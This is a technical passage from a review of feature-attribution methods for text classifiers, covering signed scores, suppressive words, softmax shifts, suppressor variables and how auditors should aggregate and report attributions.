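The experiment raises a feature's activation, and the probe's weight shows how the probe would respond. The weights correlated better with direction, at 0.410. The near-zero result is therefore weak evidence against gradient scores for individual sentences. When Xie and Al-Moubayed scored 100 sentences separately and switched off active features one at a time, the correlation with direction was positive but small, at 0.144.

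On the nonlinear probe, where IG and gradient × input can disagree, they still ranked the features similarly (correlation 0.80). But neither method's correlation with the sizes of the effects in GPT-2 exceeded 0.28. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that their attributions are faithful to the model.

### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which words changed the sentiment. In 100 pairs they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, and in another 100 they deleted the only sentiment word. GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction in 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions.

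They then tested whether the scores picked out the SAE features whose activation had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scores for the individual sentence reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. The averaged scores, which are the same for SHAP, IG and gradient × input, reached 0.792 for insertions and 0.509 for deletions.

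Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion shifts many features slightly, so no single one stands out. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. Word position may also matter, because they read the activations at the last token. The inserted word comes right before the final full stop, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence.

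Even the result for insertions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the averaged scores, which don't depend on the sentence being explained, did just as well as the scores for that sentence. The changed features may simply tend to have high scores across sentences.

Attribution may still detect suppressive words despite its failure on deletions. A suppressive word lowers the output by being in the text, but in these pairs the relevant word had been removed. An auditor who wants to know what "thanks" did should run attribution on the comment that contains it.

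### Two copies of a classifier

Training the same classifier twice is another way to build in an expected answer. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) did this in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They added new layers to a pretrained model, such as BERT, to turn its activations into a class. They then trained two copies on the same data, changing only the random initial values of the new layers. Across four datasets and four pretrained models, the two copies agreed on 88 to 98% of predictions.

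Among texts on which the copies agreed, Zafar and colleagues compared the top quarter of the tokens. They divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. For a 20-token sentence, each list has five tokens, so sharing four gives 67% and sharing three gives 43%. The table shows the average overlap, along with the overlap between a trained classifier and one whose new layers were still random:

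| Method | Two trained copies | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| IG | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

In one example, both copies classified a sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive, but their top six tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common.

Zafar and colleagues treat the two copies as functionally equivalent and conclude that the methods fail the test. That conclusion is too strong for IG, because its scores depend only on the function a network computes. If the scores differ by more than numerical error, the functions differ too, even if the labels usually agree. The copies may rely on different words, especially in a review that gives several reasons for the same verdict. An auditor should therefore explain the exact copy in use, because the explanation may not hold after retraining.

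The comparison with the untrained classifier is more worrying, because the plain gradient picked much the same tokens whether or not the new layers had been trained. Zafar and colleagues combined the gradient's coordinates using the L2 norm and fine-tuned at most the last two layers of the pretrained model, so the large gradients may come mostly from the layers that both classifiers share.

This also raises a doubt about the L2 norm's success with planted shortcuts. The norm might rank "#0" highly because the token is unusual, whether or not the classifier relies on it. One could test this by checking how the norm ranks the same token in an ordinary text, where it appears alone and has no effect.

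### Choosing a configuration

Gradient × input and the mean of the gradient were consistently poor choices in the tests on BERT and DistilBERT. IG's baseline mattered more in some tests than in others. On planted shortcuts, switching from padding to the mask token raised IG's average precision in BERT from 0.36 to 0.65, while on mosaics IG did well with every special token as its baseline. A high TextFocus score requires most of the attribution to have the right sign in each text, and IG can achieve that without ranking the decisive token first.

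How one combines the embedding coordinates into a token score can matter even more. Zafar and colleagues removed the highest-scored tokens from IMDb reviews until BERT changed its prediction. This took 39% of the tokens on average when they combined the IG scores with the L2 norm, although the norm discards the signs. It took 74% with a signed dot product, which is worse than the 58% for random scores.

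A developer with access to the training data can choose between configurations by planting a shortcut and checking which ones find it. The shortcut should resemble the kind she worries about, because a configuration that finds a simple shortcut may miss a more complex one. On IMDb reviews, gradient × input found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but its precision was 0.35 when the shortcut token depended on a second token for context.

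## Can the sign of a negative score be trusted?

A score of −1.5 for "thanks" means that the word's presence lowers the explained output, relative to a baseline and given certain other words. An auditor can still find the suppressive words if only the size of the score is wrong, but if the sign is wrong, she will think a word made the classifier more likely to flag an insult when it made the classifier less likely to do so. Some negative scores are errors, while others correctly measure something other than what she wanted to know.

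### "Not good"

Let $g$ be 1 if a film review contains "good" and $n$ be 1 if it contains "not", and let the sentiment logit be

$$f = g\,(1-2n)$$

"Good" alone gives a logit of +1, "not" alone gives 0, and "not good" gives −1. With a baseline of neither word, the scores for "not good" are:

| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Ablation effect | −1 | −2 | −3 |
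| IG | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley value | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The −1 for "good" is a correct ablation effect, because deleting "good" leaves "not" and raises the logit from −1 to 0. "Good" is therefore a suppressive feature in this phrase, but this does not imply that the classifier treats it as a negative word in general.

The Shapley value of "good" is 0 because it averages two opposite effects. "Good" raises the classifier's output by 1 if it is added before "not" and lowers it by 1 if it is added after. IG also gives 0, because the slope with respect to "good" falls steadily from +1 at the baseline to −1 at the input. A word that the classifier ignores would get 0 as well, so the score alone doesn't distinguish an irrelevant word from one whose effect reverses. Running the classifier on all four combinations of the two words can distinguish them. It is most informative to report both effects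 of "good", which are +1 without "not" and −1 with it.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, give a similar example, $(x_1-x_2)^2$ at (1, 1). IG gives both features 0 against a zero baseline, although removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1. They suspect that this kind of cancellation is one reason IG did no better than random scores on SwinT, an image transformer. They suggest averaging over several paths as a remedy, and say this averaging is why their results improved when they added noise to the points on IG's path.

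But the remedy doesn't work in their own example. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $2(x_1-x_2)$, and noise with a mean of zero leaves its average at 0. Any method that satisfies completeness and treats the two features alike must give both of them 0, because the output is the same at the input and the baseline. The noise probably helped for another reason. It might help to escape the long saturated stretches of the path that Cai and colleagues also mention.

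### Which output goes down?

In a softmax classifier, a feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability. Suppose a classifier has two classes with equal logits, and a word adds 0.2 to the target class's logit and 1.0 to the other's. The target's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.31. The word's score would then be +0.2 if computed for the logit but negative if computed for the probability.

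Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor and work out when it occurs. The softmax turns the logits $o_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_y=\frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Let $p_k$ be the probabilities without the feature, and let the feature add $\xi_k$ to the logit of class $k$. The target's new probability is

$$p_y^{\text{new}}=\frac{p_y\,e^{\xi_y}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{\xi_k}}$$

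This is lower than $p_y$ if $e^{\xi_y}$ is smaller than the denominator. Moving the target's own term to the left and dividing by $1-p_y$ gives the condition

$$e^{\xi_y}<\sum_{k\neq y}\frac{p_k}{1-p_y}\,e^{\xi_k}$$

The right side averages the feature's effect on the rival classes, weighting each class by its probability before the feature was added. The target's probability falls whenever this average exceeds the feature's effect on the target.

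Because the weights depend on the rest of the text, the same word can have different signs in two comments even if every logit is linear. Take a classifier with the classes toxic, spam and harmless, and a word that adds 0.2 to the toxic logit, 1.0 to the spam logit and nothing to the harmless one:

| Probabilities without the word (toxic / spam / harmless) | Toxic probability with the word |
|---|---|
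| 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 / 0.02 / 0.38 | 0.63 |

The word lowers the toxic probability if spam has more than about 13% of the probability not assigned to toxic. An auditor who explains the toxic logit will see +0.2 for both comments and miss that the word lowered the toxic probability of the first.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

Explaining a single logit has a more basic problem. Add any function $c(x)$ to all of the logits, and the softmax cancels it:

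$$\frac{e^{o_y+c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{o_k+c(x)}}=\frac{e^{o_y}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Adding the same function $c$ of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it adds the gradient of $c$ to the gradient of every logit. One of Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks contained such a shift.

The shift can also reverse a sign. Suppose the linear toxicity classifier has two outputs, a toxic logit equal to the one used so far and a harmless logit fixed at 0. "Thanks" then scores −1.5 for the toxic logit. Adding 3 to both logits whenever the comment contains "thanks" changes the score to +1.5 but leaves the probabilities for every comment unchanged. Ordinary training compares probabilities with labels, and that comparison doesn't favor either version. A developer could also add such a shift on purpose to hide a word's suppressive effect.

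The difference between two logits avoids this, because $c(x)$ appears in both and drops out:

$$o_y-o_k=\log\frac{p_y}{p_k}$$

The difference between the toxic and harmless logits depends only on the probabilities. For "thanks", the toxic logit minus the harmless logit gives −1.5 in both versions. A two-class model with a single logit already outputs this difference, so the earlier examples with one toxicity logit are unaffected.

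With three or more classes, one has to choose which rival class to compare against. In the spam example, the word scores −0.8 for toxic minus spam and +0.2 for toxic minus harmless, in every comment. These two scores describe the classifier better than either the toxic logit or the toxic probability does. To determine only whether a word makes the toxic label more or less likely, the log-odds of toxic against everything else, $\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$, are a better choice. Like the logit differences, they are unaffected by shifts. Ablating a word always changes them with the same sign as it changes the probability, and that sign will still vary with the comment, as it should.

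### How far back the average reaches

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, show that the sign of an IG score can depend on the perturbation level, which is the fraction of the path from the input to the baseline over which the gradient is averaged. Standard IG covers the whole path and then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline, a step they leave out. Their proof takes a single pixel to which the classifier responds in a wave of one frequency, and shows that the average gradient can be positive at one perturbation level and negative at another.

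For one feature, the sign of the average slope depends only on whether the output at the far end of the stretch is higher or lower. Take the earlier classifier that counts "thanks", in which $t$ thanks change the logit by $-1.75\,t+0.25\,t^2$. For a comment with five thanks, here is the average slope for different perturbation levels:

| Share of the way to the baseline | Stretch of $t$ | Average slope |
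|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | at 5 | +0.75 |
| 0.2 | 4 to 5 | +0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 to 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 to 5 | −0.5 |

Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that a negative gradient doesn't necessarily reflect a negative contribution. This is true for partial averages, but the example shows why it is a smaller problem for standard IG than it sounds. Stopping at $t=2$ amounts to using two thanks as the baseline, and five thanks do give the same logit as two. Each row correctly compares the comment with a different alternative. If the baseline means "no thanks", only the last row is relevant, and with one feature its sign is always right.

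With several features, completing the path no longer guarantees the correct sign. IG got the sign of "thanks" wrong in the classifier with a bump between real words. A sensible precaution is to check whether a word's derivative changes sign along the path. If it doesn't, the sign of the score can't depend on where the averaging stops. If it does, as for "good" in "not good", the score combines positive and negative contributions, and the word is worth testing directly. The check takes no extra runs because IG already computes the derivatives at each step, but it can't detect a derivative that has the wrong sign along the entire path.

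Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer to square the gradients before averaging so that positive and negative values don't cancel. On ImageNet photographs, squaring improved IG's score on a pixel-deletion test from 0.182 to 0.168 (lower is better). However, they ranked the pixels by the negative of the signed gradient, so the comparison isn't a clean test of whether signs help. Squaring also can't identify suppressive words because it discards the sign, as do the unsigned ways of reducing an embedding to one number.

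### Deleting the top word

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, proposed a test for signs alone. It finds the feature $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and records how much the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$ falls:

$$\Delta C=p_{\hat y}(x)-p_{\hat y}(x\setminus x^*)$$

Removing a feature with a positive score should lower the probability, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. An explanation violates this test if the score and $\Delta C$, the drop in probability, have opposite signs. The violation ratio is the share of inputs on which this happens. Liu and colleagues removed features in three ways (cutting them out, setting their attention to 0 and replacing them with a mask) and averaged the results.

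They were mainly interested in attention weights, which many people had read as explanations. An attention weight is never negative, so it can't identify a suppressive word. Multiplying it by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight adds a sign. The table shows violation ratios for both scores, and for versions that use only the size or only the sign of the gradient:

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | Questions about images |
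|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

On Yelp, the top word by attention suppressed the prediction in almost a third of the reviews. With the full gradient, violations nearly disappeared.

The method in the second row halves the violations on Yelp without using signs. Multiplying by the size of the gradient changes which word ranks first. The new top word evidently supports the prediction more often, and when it does, a positive score passes the test. A method that never gives a negative score can therefore do well on this test if it tends to rank supporting words first.

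For the gradient methods, the results depend heavily on the architecture. IG had a violation ratio of 4% on one model that answers questions about images and 23% on a convolutional network. The averages over all the datasets were:

| Score | Older attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Gradient × input | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| IG | 0.095 | 0.419 |
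| Attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |

The older models were mostly recurrent and convolutional text networks with an attention layer on top. The two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, only answered questions about images, so the right-hand column isn't direct evidence about text classifiers. Still, gradient × input did worse than random scores on these transformers, which is a reason for caution. Layer normalisation, which distorts gradient × input scores, may be part of the cause. Liu and colleagues also found that violations became more common for almost every method as they added nonlinear layers to the text networks.

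Standard deletion tests didn't detect these errors. On LXMERT, Liu and colleagues found that explanations had almost the same distribution of comprehensiveness and sufficiency at each violation level. They suggest this is because the tests average over many features, and the features ranked just below the top mostly had the right sign.

However, a low violation ratio is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test checks only one feature per input. If we explain the label "harmless" for "you idiot, please go, thanks", the score for "idiot" is the largest in magnitude and is negative. Deleting "idiot" makes the comment look more harmless, so the explanation passes even if it gives "please" and "thanks" the wrong signs. The test also ignores the size of the effect. A change of 0.001 in the wrong direction counts as a violation, but a top word with no effect doesn't.

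The test also takes the ablation effect as the truth, so it can fail an exact Shapley value. Suppose that a review contains "good" and two qualifiers, each of which takes away 60% of that word's effect:

$$f=g\,(1-0.6\,a-0.6\,b)$$

With all three words present, the logit is −0.2. The Shapley values, which equal the IG scores here, are +0.4 for "good" and −0.3 for each qualifier. "Good" has the largest score, and it is positive, but deleting the word raises the logit from −0.2 to 0. The test therefore records a violation even though the Shapley value is exact.

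A better check for suppressive words is to delete every word with a negative score, one at a time, and count how often the output rises. For a single comment, gradients add little to this check because the deletions already give the signs. On a sample of comments, the check shows how often the method's negative signs agree with deletion, which is useful when there are too many remaining comments to test word by word. TextFocus also checks the sign of every score, but it uses the labels of the joined texts instead of deletion.

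Retraining tests such as ROAR can make signed scores look worse than they are. Cai and colleagues point out that when ROAR removes the highest-scored features, those with negative scores remain and can become more informative. Suppose "match" appears in articles about sport and about dating, but suggests sport more strongly. It gets a positive score in sport articles and a negative one in dating articles. Removing the highest-scored words deletes "match" from the sport articles but leaves it in the dating articles, so the retrained classifier can learn that "match" indicates dating.

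The effect can be large. Cai and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels with the highest IG scores from images of handwritten digits, and the retrained network was still 97% accurate, compared with 79% after random removal. By ROAR's criterion, IG is much worse than random. When they kept only the top 10% instead, accuracy was 99%, which makes IG look excellent. This version can also leak the class, because the choice of pixels depends on the class being explained, and the retrained network may recognise the class from the pattern of gaps.

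### Suppressor variables

A score can have the right sign and size and still mislead people about the world. Suppose that a moderation system counts the rude words in a comment. Some are the writer's own insults, $y$, and some are words she quotes from others, $h$. How much people quote has nothing to do with how insulting they are. The classifier reads two features, the total count and the number of rude words inside quotation marks:

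$$x_1=y+h,\qquad x_2=h$$

The logit $x_1-x_2$ equals $y$ exactly. Without $x_2$, the classifier would confuse people who quote insults with people who make them. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the label but cancels noise in another variable.

For a comment with one insult and three quoted rude words, $x_1=4$ and $x_2=3$. The classifier is linear, so with a zero baseline every method gives the same scores, +4 and −3. The −3 is faithful, since setting $x_2$ to 0 would raise the logit from 1 to 4. But $x_2$ alone does not help predict $y$, so the negative score does not mean that comments with quotations are less toxic.

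A suppressor variable doesn't have to be a suppressive feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the informative feature is $x_1=y-x_2$. The best classifier adds the two features, so the suppressor variable, $x_2$, gets a weight of +1. Even in the quotation example, the sign depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an average comment that contains one quoted rude word, a comment with none gets a score of +1 for $x_2$.

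Looking only at the largest scores doesn't solve the problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a more general case in which both features contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Only $x_1$ contains the signal. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

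If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in $x_1$ is three times as large, the suppressor variable gets a weight 2.4 times the size of the informative feature's. Wilming and colleagues show that the gradient, IG, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. A deletion test does too, because the classifier predicts worse without it.

Haufe and colleagues regard this as a serious failure. They propose that a non-zero score should imply a statistical association between the feature and the true label, and argue that most uses of attribution rely on this. For example, a patient's age may have no connection with a disease, but a good model may still need it to adjust a blood-pressure reading. If the model gives weight to age, a doctor may distrust it, and a researcher looking for causes of the disease might waste time on age. Haufe and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's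 function alone isn't enough to diagnose models or data.

One reply is that attribution is supposed to describe the model. Cai and colleagues say that attribution reflects what the model has learned, which may differ from how useful each feature is in the data. Giving $x_2$ a score of 0 would satisfy Haufe and colleagues' requirement, but it would wrongly imply that changing $x_2$ has no effect on the logit.

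Part of the disagreement is about what it means to change a feature. Haufe and colleagues note that intervening on the suppressor variable in their example wouldn't affect the model's output. This is true if the intervention happens in the world. A writer who quotes one more rude word raises both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the logit stays the same. But a writer who puts quotation marks around her own insult raises only $x_2$, and the logit falls by 1. The negative score correctly reveals this loophole, which a purely statistical analysis of honest comments would miss.

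The same distinction matters for protected attributes such as gender. Haufe and colleagues say that a high score for gender doesn't necessarily mean that the model "uses" it, because the model may only be removing gender-related variation from other features. That could be a good reason to include it. But if changing only the recorded gender would change the decision, the model uses gender in the sense that matters for faithfulness, and whether this is acceptable is a separate question.

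### PatternLocal

A known way to remove suppressor variables from the explanation of a linear model is to report each feature's covariance with the model's output instead of its weight. In the quotation example the output is $y$, so $x_1$ gets a score equal to the variance of $y$ and $x_2$ gets 0.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend this to individual predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts by approximating the model around the input with a linear one, using LIME, KernelSHAP or gradients. Let $w$ be the weights of that approximation and $\tilde y=w^{\top}x$ its output. PatternLocal then takes the training examples, gives more weight to those close to the input, and scores feature $j$ by

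$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the scores stable when few examples are nearby. Gjølbye and colleagues use the approximation's output instead of the true labels because they want to explain the model rather than the task.

They illustrate it with two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a distractor $d$:

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d$$

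The label depends on whether $s_1s_2$ is positive, so a good classifier computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. Its slope with respect to the suppressor variable $x_3$ is $s_1-s_2$, which is almost never 0, so gradient methods give $x_3$ a nonzero score. PatternLocal uses the covariance of $x_3$ with the linear approximation, which is proportional to $w_1-w_2+w_3$. These weights are the slopes $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1-s_2$, so the covariance is 0.

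Gjølbye and colleagues state the calculation for any weighting by closeness, but they use the covariances of the whole dataset, so it is less general than they claim. If the weighting is very tight, the examples with most of the weight are spread roughly equally in all directions around the input, and their features are almost uncorrelated. The score of $x_3$ then becomes proportional to its slope again. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to capture how the features vary together, but narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold.

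In nonlinear tasks on images with shapes hidden in noise, PatternLocal placed its scores closer to the true shapes than the other attribution methods did. Simple edge detectors did about as well or better in one setting, where the shapes moved and rotated in correlated noise. PatternLocal also did well on brain scans with artificial lesions. All of these tests used the absolute values of the scores, so they provide no evidence about signs.

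PatternLocal would be harder to apply to text. It compares the same feature across many examples, and Gjølbye and colleagues warn that this may not work for user-generated content, where examples don't line up. For instance, the fifth token of one comment has no particular relation to the fifth token of another. Word counts or SAE features would be more suitable because each keeps its meaning from text to text.

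PatternLocal can also give scores to features that the classifier does not use. If people who write "thanks" often write "cheers" too, "cheers" will correlate with the output of a toxicity classifier that uses only "thanks", and will get a negative score even though deleting it would not change the output. PatternLocal scores are therefore best read alongside an ordinary attribution. For the quoted rude words, the attribution of −3 means that the classifier subtracts them, and a pattern score of 0 means that quoting is unrelated to its output across comments.

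## How should an audit score suppressive features?

An auditor with a correct signed score for every word still has to decide how to report the negative ones. She can leave the scores as they are, drop the minus signs, drop the negative scores, or add up the positive and negative scores separately. These four rules produce very different accounts of a decision from the same scores.

### Four rules for one comment

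In the linear toy classifier, "you idiot, please go, thanks" has a toxicity logit of −0.4, compared with −1.0 for a comment with none of the four scored words. The scores of those words add up to the difference, 0.6. People often report scores as shares of a total, and the rule determines which total they divide by:

| Word | Score | Share of the net sum (0.6) | Share of the absolute values (5.4) | Share of the positive scores (3.0) | Share of its own sign's total |
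|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | +2.4 | 400% | 44% | 80% | 80% of +3.0 |
| "you" | +0.6 | 100% | 11% | 20% | 20% of +3.0 |
| "please" | −0.9 | −150% | 17% | 0% | 37.5% of −2.4 |
| "thanks" | −1.5 | −250% | 28% | 0% | 62.5% of −2.4 |

Signed scores are easier to read in logits than as percentages. The figure of 400% is correct but hard to use, because the positive and negative scores nearly cancel and leave a small total to divide by. If the weight of "please" were −1.6 instead of −0.9, the net sum would be −0.1 and the share of "idiot" would be −2,400%, although the word would still add 2.4 to the logit.

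With absolute values, "thanks" correctly ranks second, but the reader can't tell that it counted against the toxic label. With positive scores only, both polite words disappear. Yet deleting "please" would raise the logit to 0.5 and deleting "thanks" would raise it to 1.1, so either deletion would get the comment labelled toxic.

Separate totals avoid these problems. The logit starts at −1.0, rises by 3.0 because of "idiot" and "you", and falls by 2.4 because of "please" and "thanks". This accounts for the final −0.4 and shows that the comment passed only narrowly.

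Positive-only scoring hides different words depending on which output we explain. If we explain the harmless label, "thanks" gets 62.5% of the positive total, "please" gets 37.5%, and the insult is hidden instead.

Ranking can hide suppressive words even when the scores keep their signs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the properties researchers want from explanations, ranks features from the largest weight to the smallest. For our comment, that order is "idiot", "you", "go", "please", "thanks". A top-three list would include "go", which the classifier ignores, and leave out "please" and "thanks", the two words that changed the verdict.

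### Matching the rule to the question

The best rule depends on what the auditor wants to know, and so does the choice of texts:

| Question | Texts to examine | How to score |
|---|---|---|
| What drove this decision? | the disputed comment | signed scores ranked by size, with both totals |
| What does the model rely on at all? | a representative sample | mean absolute scores, with the split between signs |
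| What lets harmful text pass? | harmful comments that the classifier passed | negative scores for the toxic output, most negative first |
| Does a protected attribute matter? | pairs of comments that differ only in the attribute | signed difference in each pair, and its mean size |

An explanation of a single decision should include both positive and negative contributions, because the decision depends on whether their sum crosses a cut-off. One exception is a document that has to give reasons on one side only, such as a lender's refusal letter, where it is right to leave out the factors that helped the applicant.

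To find out what lets harmful text pass, an auditor should start with comments that human moderators judged toxic but the classifier didn't. Most comments in a random sample are harmless, and a large negative score for "thanks" in those may do no damage. She can then add the suspected word to insults that the classifier caught and count how many now pass. She can't get this count from the scores alone, because they describe words that are already in a comment. "You idiot", for example, has a logit of 2.0. Adding "thanks" lowers it to 0.5, which is still toxic. Adding "please" as well lowers it to −0.4, and the comment passes.

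For protected attributes such as gender or race, Subhash and colleagues describe tests that change only the attribute. Attribution against a mask token instead compares each word with the mask. Suppose the name of one ethnic group scores +1.0 in a comment and the name of another would score +0.9. Both scores are large, but swapping the names changes the logit by only 0.1. If the scores were +0.4 and −0.4, each would look modest, but the swap would change the logit by 0.8. An auditor worried about unequal treatment should therefore measure how much the logit changes when the names are swapped.

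She should also check whether the explanations are equally faithful for both groups, a property that Subhash and colleagues call homogeneity. If the scores predict ablation effects well for comments about one group and badly for comments about the other, comparing the two sets of scores could be misleading.

The number of false alarms an auditor can accept also varies. Subhash and colleagues contrast people who will act on a list of features, for whom every listed feature should change the output, with a scientist who would rather weed out false leads than miss a discovery. A refusal letter is closer to the first case. A search for loopholes is closer to the second, since rerunning the classifier quickly exposes a false lead.

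### Averaging over many documents

Most audits cover more than one text, so the auditor has to combine scores across documents. Averaging signed scores can make an important feature look irrelevant:

| Scores in four comments | Signed mean | Mean absolute score | Mean positive part / mean negative part |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| +1, +1, 0, 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 / 0 |

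The signed mean doesn't distinguish the first feature from the second, which the classifier ignores, and positive-only scoring doesn't distinguish the first from the third. The mean absolute score ranks the first feature highest but doesn't show that its effect reverses. Only the separate means identify all three. If the first feature were the name of an ethnic group, a signed mean of 0 would wrongly suggest that the classifier treats comments about the group neutrally.

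The auditor must also decide whether to average a feature's score over all documents or only those that contain it. A word that appears in 2% of comments and scores −1.5 in each has a mean of −0.03 over all comments. The −1.5 is the relevant score for a loophole, because a sender can choose to use the word, while the −0.03 better describes how the classifier behaves on typical traffic.

A word's positive and negative scores can also cancel out because many tools explain whichever class the model predicts, and that class varies between inputs. The toy classifier labels "you idiot, thanks" toxic, so "thanks" scores −1.5 for the toxic class. It labels "you idiot, please go, thanks" harmless, so "thanks" scores +1.5 for the harmless class. The average is 0, although the word has the same effect on the classifier in both comments.

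The remedy is to explain the same output throughout. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked language models to classify patients' diabetes risk as high or low. They always explained the log-odds of "high" against "low", using the gradient times the activation at each token. When the prompt to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct stated that missed cases and false alarms were equally costly, the scores of several tokens, including "148" and "diabetes", shifted from "high" towards "low". Because the explained output was the same for both prompts, a change in the predicted class can't account for the shift. But this kind of score often has the wrong sign in transformers, so ablation would be needed to establish that those tokens' effects changed.

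A ratio of averages can cause further trouble. In *BiPETE*, Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on health records to predict alcohol and substance use disorders in patients with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. For each medical code, they divided its mean IG score among correctly identified cases by its mean among correctly identified controls. They took a ratio above 1 to mean that the code pushed the prediction towards the disorder, and a ratio below 1 to mean that it pushed the prediction away. They dropped codes whose two means had opposite signs.

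This ratio doesn't preserve the direction of the effect. If a code averages −0.2 among cases and −0.1 among controls, the ratio is 2, which counts as a sign of high risk, even though the code lowered the predicted risk on average in both groups. Averages of +0.1 among cases and +0.2 among controls give a ratio of 0.5, which counts as protective. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, has a ratio of 0.01 in the depression group and appears among the indicators of low risk. The ratio shows only that naloxone's mean score was much closer to zero among cases than among controls.

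Ratios also become huge when the denominator is close to 0, which may be why nerve disorders of the lower limb reached 270 in the smaller group. The selection also removes much of what an auditor would look for. It drops codes with opposite signs, including some whose effect depends on context, and it keeps only correct predictions, which excludes the missed cases, where suppressive features could have done the most harm.

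### Absolute values in a clinical classifier

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, use absolute values for one purpose and signs for another. Their classifiers read hospital discharge notes and predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. An SAE inside each classifier supplies features that correspond roughly to concepts, such as palliative care or walking without help. Feature $j$ gets the score

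$$A_j=\sum_t z_{t,j}\;\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_t}\cdot d_j$$

where $s$ is the logit for death, $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $z_{t,j}$ is the strength of the feature there, and $d_j$ is the direction that the feature adds to the activation. This is gradient × input for an SAE feature, with "feature switched off" as the baseline.

Mu and Chen rank features by $|A_j|$ to judge overall importance, and by signed $A_j$ when they present the evidence for one patient. Absolute values are useful because experts have time to review only a few hundred of the dictionary's 8,192 features. Ranking by magnitude directs them to the features with the largest influence, whether positive or negative.

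Looking only at positive scores would have missed some of those. In one set of results, the patient's ability to walk independently had the largest average effect, at −0.29, while the largest positive average was +0.21.

To test the scores, Mu and Chen removed features one at a time from 30 notes and measured the change in the logit. They tested about 180 features per note, combining the 100 most active with the 100 highest-scored. The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.976 with the ablation effects. They did far better than the relevance-propagation rules did for individual words in BERT.

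The location of the features may be part of the reason. Mu and Chen read them from layers 8 and 11 of the encoder, so the gradient passes through only the last few layers, which may be close to linear in the features. An auditor who differentiates all the way back to the words doesn't have this advantage.

The test also left out notes with predicted probabilities below 0.05 or above 0.95, and the scores may be less accurate for these very confident predictions. It removed features one at a time, so it doesn't show how well the scores predict the effect of removing several together.

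The sizes of the scores were less accurate than their order, with an average error of 38% of the average effect. Mu and Chen say that this doesn't substantially affect ranking or sign, which is plausible for the features with the largest effects. But a feature with a small effect can easily get the wrong sign without lowering the rank correlation much. A high rank correlation also doesn't validate an auditor's totals of the positive and negative scores, because those totals depend on the scores' sizes.

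Mu and Chen use $|A_j|$ for overall importance, but their tables for the whole patient group average the signed scores over the notes in which a feature is active. Features whose scores are positive in some notes and negative in others can therefore drop out of these tables.

Some of the averages also have surprising signs. The feature that averages +0.21 responds to a "soft" abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds, which is usually reassuring. Another, for clinical improvement, averages +0.09. The classifier may have learned something odd, the feature may act as a suppressor variable, or the label may be wrong.

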